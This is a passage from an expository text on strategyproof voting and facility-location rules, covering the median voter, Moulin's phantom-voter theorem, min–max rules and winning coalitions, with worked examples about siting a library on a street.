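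Under a stricter version, a group succeeds if one member gains and none loses. Procaccia and Tennenholtz use the weaker version, partly because some of their results, which extend to problems with two facilities, do not satisfy the stricter one. They argue that where nobody can make payments, a person who gains nothing has no reason to join. The choice hardly matters for one library on a street. Anyone who lives at or below the library strictly loses when it moves up, so the argument above still holds.

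The median can still be manipulated through bribery. If the resident at 30 reported 60, the library would move to 60. The residents at 60 and 90 would each be 30 closer to it, and the resident at 30 would be 30 further away. If a unit of distance is worth one pound to everybody, the two who benefit could each pay 20 pounds for this lie, and all three would be 10 pounds better off. Group strategyproofness does not rule out such a deal because it assumes that residents make no side payments.

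In some related problems, a group can manipulate a rule that no individual can. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) considers people who each submit an interval instead of a point. A median rule is efficient, anonymous and strategyproof when the number of people is odd, but no rule is efficient, anonymous and group strategyproof when there are two or more people.

### The median as majority winner

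Black's result that the median wins every majority vote follows from the same count that shows it cannot be manipulated. With 2*k* + 1 residents, at least *k* + 1 have peaks at or below the median *m* and prefer *m* to any higher site, and at least *k* + 1 have peaks at or above *m* and prefer *m* to any lower site.

The same majorities ensure that, of two sites on the same side of the median, the one nearer the median wins. On the street, 40 beats 50 because the residents at 10, 20 and 30 all prefer it. A council that started at 90 and repeatedly voted on small shifts would end up at 30.

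With an even number of people, there may be ties. Suppose a sixth resident moves in at 70. The middle reports are then 30 and 60, and no site between them loses a majority vote to any other. Building halfway between them, at 45, is open to manipulation, because the resident at 60 can report 70, which makes the middle reports 30 and 70 and moves the library to 50, closer to home. Procaccia and Tennenholtz always take the lower of the two middle reports, here 30. That is always the third lowest of the six, and because the rank is fixed, the rule is group strategyproof.

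A second proof that groups cannot gain uses majority voting and does not depend on the line. Suppose site *a* beats every other site in a majority vote when everyone is honest, and a group lies so that site *b* becomes the winner. If every member of the group gains, they all truly prefer *b* to *a*. The majority who prefer *a* to *b* are therefore all honest and still report *a* above *b*. So *a* still beats *b* in the reported votes, and *b* cannot be the winner.

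This proof, which *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* gives for a single liar, assumes that the reports always produce a majority winner. The resident with the ranking *zyx* who reported *zxy* violated this assumption by creating a cycle, which left the outcome to the fallback. No such cycle can arise if an odd number of people report and the council accepts only rankings that are single-peaked along the same street.

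The survey also cites a theorem by Campbell and Kelly covering every combination of rankings with a majority winner, single-peaked or not. When the number of voters is odd, choosing the majority winner is the only rule on this larger set that is strategyproof, onto and not dictatorial. Residents on a street can tell fewer lies, so other rules are also strategyproof there, including building at the lowest report. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, nevertheless took the strategic argument as a strong defence of the median. Every strategyproof rule that is also anonymous and efficient is the median of the reports and some added phantoms.

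## Moulin's theorem for rules that treat everyone alike

The council fixes some points on the street, called phantoms, before anyone reports, and counts them as extra votes when it takes the median.

Moulin's theorem concerns tops-only rules for *n* people who may have any single-peaked preferences. Such a rule is strategyproof and anonymous exactly when there are *n* + 1 phantoms, α(0) ≤ α(1) ≤ … ≤ α(*n*), such that

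*f*(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) = med{*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, α(0), …, α(*n*)}

for all reported peaks. The list has 2*n* + 1 entries, so it has a single middle entry even when *n* is even. If the rule must also be efficient, *n* − 1 phantoms are enough. For five residents, that means six phantoms in general and four with efficiency.

Phantoms can be at the ends of the line, which are 0 and 100 on the street. Moulin uses an infinite line, so his phantoms can also be at minus or plus infinity. Weymark credits Border and Jordan with interpreting these fixed numbers as the votes of phantom voters.

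The tops-only condition excludes some strategyproof rules. The majority vote between 25 and 75 is strategyproof and anonymous, but a resident at 50 might prefer either site, so the peaks alone do not determine the result. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, point out that the rules in Moulin's theorem can reach every point between their lowest and highest outcomes. This vote can select only 25 or 75.

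### Four phantoms on the street

Suppose the council places phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80. Together with the five homes they make the list 10, 20, 20, 30, 40, 60, 60, 80, 90, and the library goes to the fifth entry, 40. The median of the homes alone is 30, and their average is 42.

Nobody lives at 40, so every resident would like the library somewhere else. Removing one resident's report from the list leaves eight numbers, and the fourth and fifth are the ends of that resident's option interval. We can use these intervals to check whether any resident can move the library closer.

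| Home | Other reports and phantoms, in order | Option interval | Point nearest home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20, 20, 30, 40, 60, 60, 80, 90 | 40 to 60 | 40 |
| 20 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 60, 80, 90 | 40 to 60 | 40 |
| 30 | 10, 20, 20, 40, 60, 60, 80, 90 | 40 to 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 10, 20, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80, 90 | 30 to 40 | 40 |
| 90 | 10, 20, 20, 30, 40, 60, 60, 80 | 30 to 40 | 40 |

By misreporting, the three residents below the library can only move it up, and the two above it can only move it down. The resident at 30 has to walk 10 further than under the plain median, but no false report would shorten the walk.

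### What each phantom stands for

Each phantom is the rule's outcome when some residents report 100 and the rest report 0. If two of the five residents report 100 and the other three report 0, the combined list is 0, 0, 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100, 100, and the rule puts the library at 40. With one resident at 100 and four at 0, the library goes to 20, and with three at 100 it goes to 60.

In general, α(*k*) is the outcome when *k* people report the right end of the line and everyone else reports the left end. This definition applies to any anonymous tops-only rule, including the average, for which the six values are 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Under a strategyproof rule, these outcomes determine all the others. With five people and whole-number addresses, six numbers determine the outcome for each of about 10.5 billion possible lists of reports.

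An infinite line has no ends to report, so α(*k*) is the limit of the outcome as *k* people's reports move further and further right and the others' reports move further and further left.

### The proof

For one direction of the theorem, the counting argument for the median is enough to show that the rule is strategyproof, because phantoms act like extra residents who never change their reports. The rule is anonymous because a median does not depend on the order of the list.

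For the other direction, take any tops-only rule that is strategyproof and anonymous. The previous section showed that such a rule is uncompromising and that its outcome never moves in the opposite direction to a change in someone's report. For each *k* from 0 to *n*, let α(*k*) be the outcome when *k* people report the right end and the rest report the left end. By anonymity, this outcome doesn't depend on which *k* people report the right end. The sequence α(0), …, α(*n*) never decreases, because each step moves one person's report from the left end to the right end.

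For any set of reports, let *x* be the outcome, *k* the number of people who report points above *x*, and *j* the number who report *x* itself. The remaining *n* − *k* − *j* people report points below *x*.

Moving each report above *x* to the right end, one at a time, leaves the outcome at *x* because the rule is uncompromising. Moving each report below *x* to the left end also leaves the outcome at *x*. All the reports are then at the two ends, except the *j* reports at *x*.

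If *j* is zero, exactly *k* people are at the right end and everyone else is at the left end. The outcome at these reports is α(*k*) by definition, so *x* = α(*k*).

If *j* is not zero, moving the *j* reports from *x* to the left end cannot raise the outcome, which becomes α(*k*), so α(*k*) ≤ *x*. Moving them to the right end instead cannot lower the outcome, which becomes α(*k* + *j*), so *x* ≤ α(*k* + *j*). When only one person reports *x*, the outcome therefore lies between two neighbouring phantoms.

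It remains to check that *x* is the median of the original reports and the phantoms. The entries at or below *x* include *n* − *k* reports and the *k* + 1 phantoms from α(0) to α(*k*), for a total of *n* + 1. The entries at or above *x* include *k* + *j* reports and the *n* − *k* − *j* + 1 phantoms from α(*k* + *j*) to α(*n*), again *n* + 1. Only the median of 2*n* + 1 entries has at least *n* + 1 entries at or below it and at least *n* + 1 at or above it, so the proof is complete.

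In the example, two residents live above the library and none live at it, so it stands at α(2) = 40. If the resident at 30 moved to 50, the library would move to 50 too, because two people would still live above it, one would live at it, and 50 lies between α(2) = 40 and α(3) = 60.

This argument is close to that of Jennings and colleagues, who build their analysis on the outcomes at the extremes. It also shows that each rule has only one set of phantoms, so two councils that choose different phantoms will reach different decisions for at least one set of reports.

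### Efficiency removes two phantoms

An efficient rule must build at 0 when all five residents live at 0, and at 100 when they all live at 100, so α(0) = 0 and α(5) = 100. These two phantoms are always at the bottom and top of the list, so leaving out both does not change the median. The remaining *n* − 1 phantoms can be anywhere.

Conversely, any rule with *n* − 1 phantoms is efficient. The list then has 2*n* − 1 entries, so the median is the *n*th lowest. Only phantoms can lie below the lowest peak, and there are *n* − 1 of them, so the median cannot be below the lowest peak. For the same reason, it cannot be above the highest peak.

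Requiring the rule to be onto has the same effect as requiring efficiency. The outcome is lowest when everyone reports 0, so the facility can never be below 15 under a rule with α(0) = 15. An onto rule must therefore have α(0) = 0 and α(*n*) = 100, which makes it efficient.

The version with *n* + 1 phantoms is useful when the council will build on only part of the street, say between 25 and 75. With three phantoms at 25 and three at 75, the library goes to the median home if that lies in the permitted stretch, and otherwise to the nearer end of it. If everyone lived at 10, the library would go to 25, which is inefficient, but nobody would have a reason to lie.

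### Where to put the phantoms

The theorem leaves the council free to choose the phantoms. For the same five homes, the library can end up anywhere from 10 to 90, depending on where the council places the four phantoms.

| Phantoms | Library | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | lowest report |
| 0, 0, 0, 100 | 20 | second-lowest report |
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 30 | ordinary median |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 40 | evenly spread phantoms |
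| 0, 50, 50, 100 | 50 | default at 50, which four of the five can move |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | default at 50, which only all five can move |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 90 | highest report |

When all the phantoms are at the ends, the library always goes to somebody's home. If *k* − 1 of them are at the right end and the other *n* − *k* at the left, the rule selects the *k*th lowest report. A phantom at one end cancels one at the other, as Arribillaga and Massó (2016) explain in *Comparing generalized median voter schemes according to their manipulability*, so an equal split gives Black's median.

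With an even number of people, *n* − 1 is odd, so the phantoms can't be split equally between the two ends. When the sixth resident moves in at 70 and the middle reports are 30 and 60, putting three phantoms at the left end and two at the right gives 30, while two at the left and three at the right gives 60. The council can also put two at each end and the fifth at 45. The library then goes to 45, halfway between the middle reports. A rule that calculates the halfway point from the reports can be manipulated, but a phantom at 45 stays there whatever anyone reports.

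If *n* − 1 phantoms are at one point, that point is a default. The library goes there unless everyone lives on the same side of it, in which case it goes to the nearest home. With the default at 5, for example, the library would go to 10, because all five residents gain from moving it that far and the resident at 10 would lose if it moved further. If all *n* + 1 phantoms are at one point, the library always goes there.

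A range of supermajority rules lies between the default and the ordinary median. Suppose there are five residents and six phantoms, with some phantoms at 50 and the rest split equally between 0 and 100. With two phantoms at 50, the library moves away from 50 only if at least four residents live on the same side of it. With four at 50, it moves only if all five do.

These requirements follow from a general rule. The median of 2*n* + 1 entries is at *y* or beyond exactly when at least *n* + 1 entries are, so the number of reports needed at *y* or beyond equals the number of phantoms below *y*, counting all *n* + 1 phantoms. With phantoms at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, the library needs two reports at 40 or beyond to reach 40, and the residents at 60 and 90 provide them. Going past 40 would take three reports beyond 40, and there are only two. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) likewise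 describes these rules as counting how many voters report a peak below a given point.

A council could run such a rule as a series of votes, proposing sites from west to east in steps of ten and asking each time whether to stop. The number of votes needed to stop is the number of phantoms further east. With evenly spread phantoms, that is five at sites 0 and 10, four at 20 and 30, and three at 40. If residents vote to stop once the proposal has reached their home, there are no votes to stop at 0, one at 10, two at 20, and three at both 30 and 40, so the library goes to 40. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2014), in *Optimal Voting Rules*, start from the successive voting procedure that European legislatures commonly use and give each alternative its own majority requirement. They show that the modified procedure can reproduce the outcome of any anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof rule.

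With honest reports, the rule with evenly spread phantoms puts the library where the average would put it once nobody could gain by changing their report. For the five residents, that location was 40. The two locations match for any set of homes, because when nobody can gain under the average, everyone living above the library reports 100 and everyone below it reports 0. The outcome therefore satisfies the same conditions as in the proof above, with phantoms at the averages of extreme reports. The phantom rule can also be defended on grounds of welfare and fairness.

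A council that uses interior phantoms has to choose how to measure the street, because evenly spaced phantoms would be in different places if it used walking minutes instead of metres, and the library might move. The *k*th lowest report is the same person's home on either scale. Jennings and colleagues prove that, apart from rules that always choose the same point, the strategyproof rules on a continuous line that do not depend on the scale are those whose phantoms are all at the ends.

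They also prove that these are the only strategyproof rules under which the outcome rises whenever everyone's report does. If all five residents moved 5 up the street, the ordinary median would move from 30 to 35, but the library would stay at 40, because the phantom there would still be the middle entry.

All the rules in the table are strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked. Arribillaga and Massó compare such rules when people may have any preference with a single favourite. They consider one rule more manipulable than another if it gives people a reason to lie under a larger set of preferences. The manipulability of an efficient rule depends only on the lowest and highest of its *n* − 1 phantoms, and it increases as the interval between them expands. The ordinary median for five residents has phantoms at both ends of the street, so it is among the most manipulable. Moving the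 phantoms to 20, 40, 60 and 80 makes the rule less manipulable, and moving them all to 50 makes it less manipulable still.

This is because a resident's option interval always touches the stretch between those two phantoms. If the phantoms are at 0 and 100, the others' reports can leave a resident with any interval on the street. If both are at 50, every option interval must include 50, so there are fewer situations in which an unusual preference makes lying worthwhile. The comparison counts the preferences under which someone could ever gain by lying, so it is a poor guide to how often they would have the chance.

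### One curve for any number of people

A list of phantoms works for only one population size. A council with five residents might place its four phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80. When a sixth resident arrives, the council needs five phantoms, and even spacing puts them at about 17, 33, 50, 67 and 83. None of the old positions remains, although the council would say that it has not changed its rule.

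Jennings and colleagues describe the rule with a single function, which they call a grading curve because the points on the line could also be the grades that a jury awards. The curve *g* takes a share of the population, from 0 to 1, and returns a location. It gives the outcome when that share of people report the right end and the rest report the left end, so the phantoms for *n* people are α(*k*) = *g*(*k*/*n*). The outcome for any reports is the highest point *y* that satisfies

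*g*(share of people reporting *y* or beyond) ≥ *y*.

Evenly spread phantoms correspond to a straight line from 0 to 100. The library then goes to the highest point *y* such that at least *y* per cent of residents report *y* or beyond. In the example, 40 per cent of residents report 40 or beyond, and no higher point qualifies. The h-index is defined similarly, as the largest *h* for which *h* of a researcher's papers have at least *h* citations each. In an earlier version of the paper, Jennings and colleagues drew the curve the other way round, mapping each location to the share of people needed to reach it.

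The median's curve is 0 for shares below one half and 100 for shares above it, and its value at exactly one half settles ties. A council that wants to move the library from 50 only when more than two-thirds of residents are on one side of 50 can set the curve to 0 below one-third, 50 from one-third to two-thirds, and 100 above that. For five residents this gives the phantoms 0, 0, 50, 50, 100 and 100, so the library moves only if at least four people are on the same side.

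Some families of rules cannot be described by a single curve. Suppose the council always builds at the second-lowest report. Two neighbourhoods each have homes at 10, 20 and 90, so each would build at 20 on its own. If they merge, the reports are 10, 10, 20, 20, 90 and 90, and the council builds at 10.

A rule is consistent if, whenever it picks the same point for two separate groups, it also picks that point for the two groups combined. Jennings and colleagues prove that an anonymous, strategyproof rule is consistent exactly when the same curve works for every number of people. A single curve is enough because the share of the merged group reporting *y* or beyond lies between the shares in the two original groups. If both shares were large enough for the library to reach *y*, the merged share is too, and if both were too small, so is the merged share.

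With a single curve on which every location is possible, it is also true that nobody gains by abstaining. Suppose a newcomer lives above the library. Their report raises the share of people at or beyond every point up to their home and lowers it for every point further on, so the library either stays where it is or moves towards them without passing their home. With evenly spread phantoms, the library moves from 40 to 50 when the sixth resident arrives at 70.

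The shape of the curve determines how far one newcomer can move the library in a large town. Suppose 50 people live at 30 and 50 at 60, and the council uses the lower of the two middle reports, which is 30. If one more person arrives at 90, the median of the 101 reports is 60, so one newcomer moves the library by 30. The same jump would occur with a million people at each address. With evenly spread phantoms, the library would start at 50 and move to about 50.5. Jennings and colleagues prove that, under a consistent rule of this kind, the influence of a small group of newcomers always shrinks to zero as the rest of the population grows if and only if the curve has no jumps.

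## Moulin's theorem for rules that treat people differently

A council may want to treat residents differently, for example because one of them paid for the building or because one address houses a family of six. Moulin's 1980 paper also covers such rules, which are not anonymous. They have one fixed number for each set of people instead of a list of phantoms.

### The min–max formula

Let *a*(*S*) be the number for the set *S*. A larger set never has a higher number, so *a*(*T*) ≤ *a*(*S*) whenever *T* contains everyone in *S*. Moulin's general theorem states that a tops-only rule for people with any single-peaked preferences is strategyproof exactly when there are numbers of this kind such that

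*f*(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) = min over all sets *S* of max{*a*(*S*), highest peak in *S*}.

For each set, the council takes the larger of the set's number and the highest peak among its members. It then builds at the smallest of the results. The empty set has no peaks, so its result is *a*(∅). Economists call these min–max rules or generalized median voter schemes.

The number *a*(*S*) is how far left the members of *S* can pull the library on their own. If they all report *a*(*S*) or lower, the result for *S* is *a*(*S*), so the library cannot end up further right, whatever the others report. They cannot guarantee a location further left, because everyone else might report 100. Each set that includes an outsider then gives 100, and each set inside *S* has a number at least as high as *a*(*S*), so the library goes exactly to *a*(*S*).

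So *a*(*S*) is the outcome when the members of *S* report the left end and everyone else reports the right end. The phantoms are also outcomes of reports like these, but they depend only on the number of people at each end. Massó and Moreno de Barreda interpret the numbers *a*(*S*) as distributing power among groups. Adding members cannot make a group weaker, so *a*(*S*) cannot rise as *S* grows.

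Weymark shows that the tops-only condition can be replaced by requiring the possible outcomes to form an interval, because the two conditions are equivalent for strategyproof rules. The majority vote between 25 and 75 fails both. The outcomes of an onto rule have no gaps, so every strategyproof onto rule is tops-only.

### An example with three residents

Three residents live on the street from 0 to 100, and resident 1 has paid for the library. The council chooses the eight numbers in the second column of this table. The last two columns show the result for each set under two lists of homes, which give the homes of residents 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

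| Set | *a*(*S*) | Homes at 70, 20, 50 | Homes at 20, 70, 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 70 | 90 |
| 2 and 3 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| All three | 0 | 70 | 90 |
| Library (smallest result) | | 60 | 40 |

Resident 1 has the most power. If resident 1 lives between 40 and 60, the library goes to their home, wherever the others live. If resident 1 lives at 20, the library goes no lower than 40 unless another resident also lives below 40. Similarly, if resident 1 lives at 70, it goes no higher than 60 unless another resident lives above 60. In the first list, if resident 3 moved from 50 to 65, the library would move from 60 to 65.

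Residents 2 and 3 can together keep the library between 40 and 60, but they cannot choose where in that stretch it goes. Neither can guarantee anything alone. Resident 1 and either of the others can together put the library anywhere on the street.

Arribillaga and Massó show that person *i* always decides alone between *a*({*i*}) and the number for everyone except *i*, provided the first is lower. Here those numbers are 40 and 60. Only one person can have such a stretch. If *i* has one and *j* is anyone else, then *a*({*j*}) is at least the number for everyone except *i*, because that group includes *j*. The number for everyone except *j* is at most *a*({*i*}), because that group includes *i*. So *a*({*j*}) is higher than the number for everyone except *j*, and *j* has no such stretch.

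The council could explain this rule without the table, as the median of a list that counts resident 1's report three times, each of the other reports once, and phantoms at 40 and 60. For the first list of homes, this gives 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 70, 70, with a median of 60. For the second, it gives 20, 20, 20, 40, 60, 70, 90, with a median of 40.

Extra votes cannot reproduce every min–max rule, however. Suppose two couples live on the street. Each couple names the higher of its two homes, and the library goes to the lower of the two named points. Either couple can then pull the library to 0 by reporting 0 together, but one person from each couple cannot. No allocation of votes has this effect. If we split the four people into two pairs, each with one person from each couple, the pairs have as many votes in total as the couples do. At least one pair therefore has at least as many votes as the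 couple with fewer votes, so it could also pull the library to 0.

### Why nobody gains by lying

Suppose a min–max rule puts the library at *x*, and someone who lives above *x* would like to move it up. The location *x* is the smallest of the sets' results, so some set has *x* as its result. This person is not in that set, because otherwise its result would be at least as high as their home. Their report cannot change that set's result, so whatever they report, the library stays at *x* or moves down.

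Someone who lives below *x* would like to move the library down, but cannot do so by lying. The lie would have to make some set that contains them give a result below *x*, so the set's number and its other members' peaks would all have to be below *x*. But the person's true home is also below *x*, so the set would already have given a result below *x* when they were honest, and the library would not have been at *x*.

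Each argument uses single-peakedness only in its last step, where a move away from someone's home has to be bad for them. If preferences may have other shapes, the distribution of power determines who could gain by lying. In the example, resident 2 can sometimes move the library within the stretch from 0 to 40 or within the stretch from 60 to 100, but never from one stretch to the other. So if resident 2 lives at 20 and prefers 60 to 40, but their preferences are otherwise single-peaked, they still have no reason to lie.

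Resident 1 with the same tastes does have a reason to lie. An honest report of 20 leaves the library somewhere from 20 to 40, depending on the others, while a report of 60 puts it at 60 for certain. If resident 1 wants above all to avoid 40, they can see the advantage of lying without knowing the neighbours' reports. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* studies lies whose advantage is visible from the outcomes that each report leaves possible. When people may have any ranking of a finite number of sites, a min–max rule is immune to such lies by any group of up to *k* people exactly when no group of that size can rule out a site other than the two end sites, and none can rule out both ends by having its members give different reports. Resident 1 can rule out every site but one, so the rule in the example fails even for *k* = 1.

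### Weymark's proof by induction

It remains to show that every strategyproof tops-only rule follows the formula. Weymark says that Moulin's proof leaves out many details, and supplies them in a proof by induction on the number of people. On a street with two ends, the argument can be shortened as follows.

With one person, the rule gives an option interval from some point *l* to some point *r*, and the library goes to the point of the interval nearest the person's peak *p*. That point is min{*r*, max{*p*, *l*}}, which is the min–max formula with *a*({1}) = *l* and *a*(∅) = *r*.

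Now suppose that the formula holds for every rule for *n* people, and take a rule for *n* + 1. Once the first *n* have reported, the last person faces an option interval from *L* to *R*, whose ends depend on those reports. If the last person's peak is *q*, the library goes to

min{*R*, max{*q*, *L*}}.

The lower end, *L*, is the outcome when the last person reports 0. Fixing that report at 0 gives a rule for the other *n* people that is still strategyproof and tops-only. By assumption, *L* therefore follows the min–max formula, with a number *l*(*S*) for each set *S* of those *n* people. The upper end, *R*, is the outcome when the last person reports 100, so by the same argument it follows the formula with numbers *r*(*S*).

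The next step is to combine the two formulas. *L* is the smallest of several results, one for each set. Taking the larger of *q* and *L* is the same as first replacing each result by *q* wherever *q* is larger and then taking the smallest. So

max{*q*, *L*} = min over *S* of max{*l*(*S*), highest peak in *S*, *q*}.

Each term on the right is the result for the set made up of *S* and the last person, with *l*(*S*) as its number. The terms in the formula for *R* are the results for the sets without the last person, with *r*(*S*) as their numbers. The library goes to the smaller of *R* and max{*q*, *L*}, which is the smallest result over all sets of the *n* + 1 people. Adding the last person to a set does not raise its number, because the outcome when they report 0 is never higher than when they report 100. The numbers therefore have the required order, which completes the induction.

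In the example, let resident 3 be the last person. If resident 1 reports 0 and resident 2 reports 100, resident 3 can place the library anywhere from 0, the number for the set {1, 3}, to 40, the number for {1}. If residents 1 and 2 swap their reports, resident 3 can place it anywhere from 60, the number for {2, 3}, to 100, the number for {2}. The two remaining combinations of extreme reports give the other four numbers.

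The same numbers give the interval for any other reports. Suppose residents 1 and 2 live at 70 and 20. For the lower end, resident 3 joins each set of the other two, and the numbers are 100 for nobody, 0 for resident 1, 60 for resident 2 and 0 for both. Taking the largest of each set's number and the homes of residents 1 and 2 in that set gives 100, 70, 60 and 70. The smallest of these is 60, which is the lower end. For the upper end, resident 3 stays out, the results are 100, 70, 100 and 70, and the smallest is 70. Resident 3 lives at 50, below the interval, so the library goes to 60.

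Weymark proves the theorem for any set of at least two points on the line, so it also applies when the council has a short list of sites. On an infinite line, limits again replace the reports of 0 and 100.

### Phantoms as a special case

Moulin proved the general theorem and the theorem about phantoms separately. Weymark derives the second from the first. If a rule is anonymous, the outcome when the members of *S* report 0 and everyone else reports 100 depends only on the size of *S*, so all sets of *k* people have the same number, *b*(*k*). Among these sets, the set of the *k* people with the lowest peaks gives the smallest result, so the council needs to look at only one set of each size.

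The calculation below is for the five residents with homes at 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90 and phantoms at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100.

| Size *k* | Fixed number *b*(*k*) | *k*th lowest home | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | none | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 10 | 80 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The smallest entry in the last column is 40, which is where the median of the homes and phantoms put the library.

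The two methods always agree. The median of 2*n* + 1 entries is the highest of the *n* + 1 lowest, which consist of the *k* lowest peaks, for some *k*, and the *n* + 1 − *k* lowest phantoms, *b*(*k*), …, *b*(*n*). The highest of these is either the *k*th lowest peak or *b*(*k*), so the median appears in the last column. It is also the smallest number in that column. For every *k*, the number in the column is the highest of *n* + 1 entries, namely the *k* lowest peaks and *b*(*k*), …, *b*(*n*), and the highest of any *n* + 1 entries is at least the median.

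The reduction also works when people report intervals instead of points. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* shows that the strategyproof rules follow a formula of the same form, with a fixed interval for each set of people. It also shows that the anonymous ones take a median of the reported intervals and *n* + 1 fixed intervals.

### Dictatorship and the number of rules

The council can make resident 1 a dictator by setting *a*(*S*) to 0 for every set that contains resident 1 and to 100 for every other set. The set {1} then gives resident 1's home. Every other set that contains resident 1 gives a result at least as high, and the rest give 100, so the library goes to resident 1's home.

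The example with three residents becomes this rule if the council lowers the number for {1} from 40 to 0 and raises the number for {2, 3} from 60 to 100, because the stretch where resident 1 decides alone then covers the whole street. If the council instead raises the number for {1} to 100 and lowers the number for {2, 3} to 0, the rule becomes the ordinary median. A council can also make someone a dictator over part of the street. If every set containing resident 1 has the number 25 and every other set has 75, the library goes to the point from 25 to 75 that is nearest resident 1's home.

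Suppose there are three possible sites. With two people, a rule is onto only if the number for nobody is the last site and the number for both people is the first. The number for each individual can be any of the three sites, so there are nine strategyproof onto rules. Two of these are dictatorships, the only rules the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would allow if people could have any ranking. With three people there are 129 rules, of which three are dictatorships and six are anonymous.

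A continuous street allows infinitely many rules, so we compare how many numbers the council has to choose. With *n* people there are 2ⁿ sets, and a general rule needs a number for each. Five people therefore require 32 numbers, while an anonymous rule needs six phantoms. With 20 people the totals are 1,048,576 and 21. Efficiency fixes two numbers in each case, *a*(∅) = 100 and the number for everyone at 0, which leaves 30 and four to choose for five people. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* describes the general class as more complicated than the anonymous one for this reason, and Jennings and colleagues set out to find simpler descriptions of it.

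### Winning coalitions

Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti, in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees* (1993), describe the same rules by listing the winning coalitions at each point, which are the groups that can keep the library at that point or further left. In terms of the min–max formula, *S* wins at *y* exactly when *a*(*S*) ≤ *y*. The library goes to the lowest point *y* at which the people who live at *y* or below form a winning coalition.

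Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues state the two main conditions on the lists. If a coalition wins at some point, every coalition that contains it also wins there, and the coalition itself wins at every point further right. In the example with three residents, the smallest winning coalitions are as follows.

| Point on the street | Smallest winning coalitions |
|---|---|
| From 0 to just below 40 | 1 with 2, 1 with 3 |
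| From 40 to just below 60 | 1 alone |
| From 60 to just below 100 | 1 alone, 2 with 3 |

At 100, the end of the street, every coalition wins. With homes at 70, 20 and 50, the council can start at 0 and move up. At 20 it passes the home of resident 2, who does not win alone. At 50 it passes resident 3's home, but residents 2 and 3 do not win together until 60, which is where the library goes.

The council could therefore run the rule as a series of votes from west to east, as with phantoms, except that it stops when the people in favour form a winning coalition rather than when there are enough of them. No later vote could contradict the decision to stop, because the group in favour and the list of winning coalitions can only grow as the council moves east.

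The same rules can also be described by which coalitions can keep the library at a point or further right. Barberà, in *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives*, gives an example with three people and four sites, numbered 1 to 4. At each site after the first, a coalition can do this only if it contains both person 1 and person 2. The library therefore goes to the lower of their two peaks, and each of them can veto any site above their own peak. If the reports are 3, 3 and 1, the library goes to site 3, and person 3's report makes no difference.

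In this form, the formula takes each set of people, finds the smaller of the set's fixed number and the lowest peak among its members, and then picks the largest of these results. The fixed number for a set is the outcome when its members report the right end and everyone else reports the left end. In the example with three residents, the number for {1} becomes 60, and with homes at 70, 20 and 50 the largest result is again 60.

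### Phantom functions

Jennings and colleagues define a phantom function as one that assigns a location to each way of dividing people between the two ends. The location must never move left when someone switches from the left end to the right. The function's values are the numbers *a*(*S*), although Jennings and colleagues label them by the people on the right.

Strategyproof tops-only rules are in one-to-one correspondence with phantom functions. The proof of the phantom theorem shows this if we record who moves to each end, not just how many people do.

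With this function, the general rule is again a median of the *n* peaks and *n* + 1 phantoms, but the phantoms depend on the order in which people live along the street. The first phantom is the outcome when everyone is at the left end. The second is the outcome when the person with the highest peak moves to the right end, the third is the outcome when the person with the second-highest peak joins them, and so on.

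In the example, when the homes are at 70, 20 and 50, resident 1 moves first, then resident 3, then resident 2. The phantoms are 0, 60, 100 and 100, and their median with the three homes is 60. When the homes are at 20, 70 and 90, resident 3 moves first and resident 1 last. The phantoms are 0, 0, 40 and 100, and the median is 40. Weymark credits a 1997 paper by Ching with an earlier median formula whose phantoms depend on the reports.

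A resident can change the list of phantoms by overtaking a neighbour, but this gives no new reason to lie. When two people report the same point, either order gives the same outcome, so the library does not jump as one overtakes the other. If both live above the library, their order does not matter, because it affects only the phantoms for divisions in which some of the people above the library are still at the left end, and those phantoms are never above the library.

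This form also takes less work than applying the min–max formula directly, which requires a result for every set. Jennings and colleagues calculate that the time this takes roughly doubles with each extra person. The median needs only *n* + 1 of the numbers once the reports are in. The min–max formula allows the same shortcut, because adding everyone who lives below a set's highest member never raises the set's result. The council can therefore compare only the sets that contain everyone up to some point on the street. With homes at 70, 20 and 50, these four sets are nobody, resident 2, residents 2 and 3, and all three, and their results are 100, 100, 60 and 70. For 20 people the council would compare 21 sets, although it would still have to settle more than a million numbers before anyone reported.

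## Distance costs and limited sites

Moulin's theorems describe the tops-only rules that are strategyproof for every single-peaked preference. Most work on facility location assumes distance costs, so a person's address determines their whole preference. Every rule is then tops-only, and some rules outside the min–max family become strategyproof.

### Fewer preferences, more safe rules

Strategyproofness sets one requirement for each combination of a true preference, a false report and the others' reports. Excluding some preferences removes the requirements that involve them and adds no new ones, so a rule that was strategyproof before remains so. A rule that was not strategyproof may become so if the only people who could gain by lying had the excluded preferences.

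Restricting preferences further does not always make new rules strategyproof. Massó and Moreno de Barreda mention elections in which any number of candidates can win. Suppose that a voter's wish to elect one candidate never depends on who else wins. If we also assume that the voter gives each candidate a fixed value and compares sets of winners by their total value, fewer preferences are possible, but the strategyproof onto rules are the same.

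### A vote between the two ends

New rules do appear on the street. Suppose the council can build only at 0 or 100. It asks residents for their addresses, counts how many live nearer to each end, and builds at the end with more residents, or at 0 if there is a tie. With homes at 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90, the library goes to 0.

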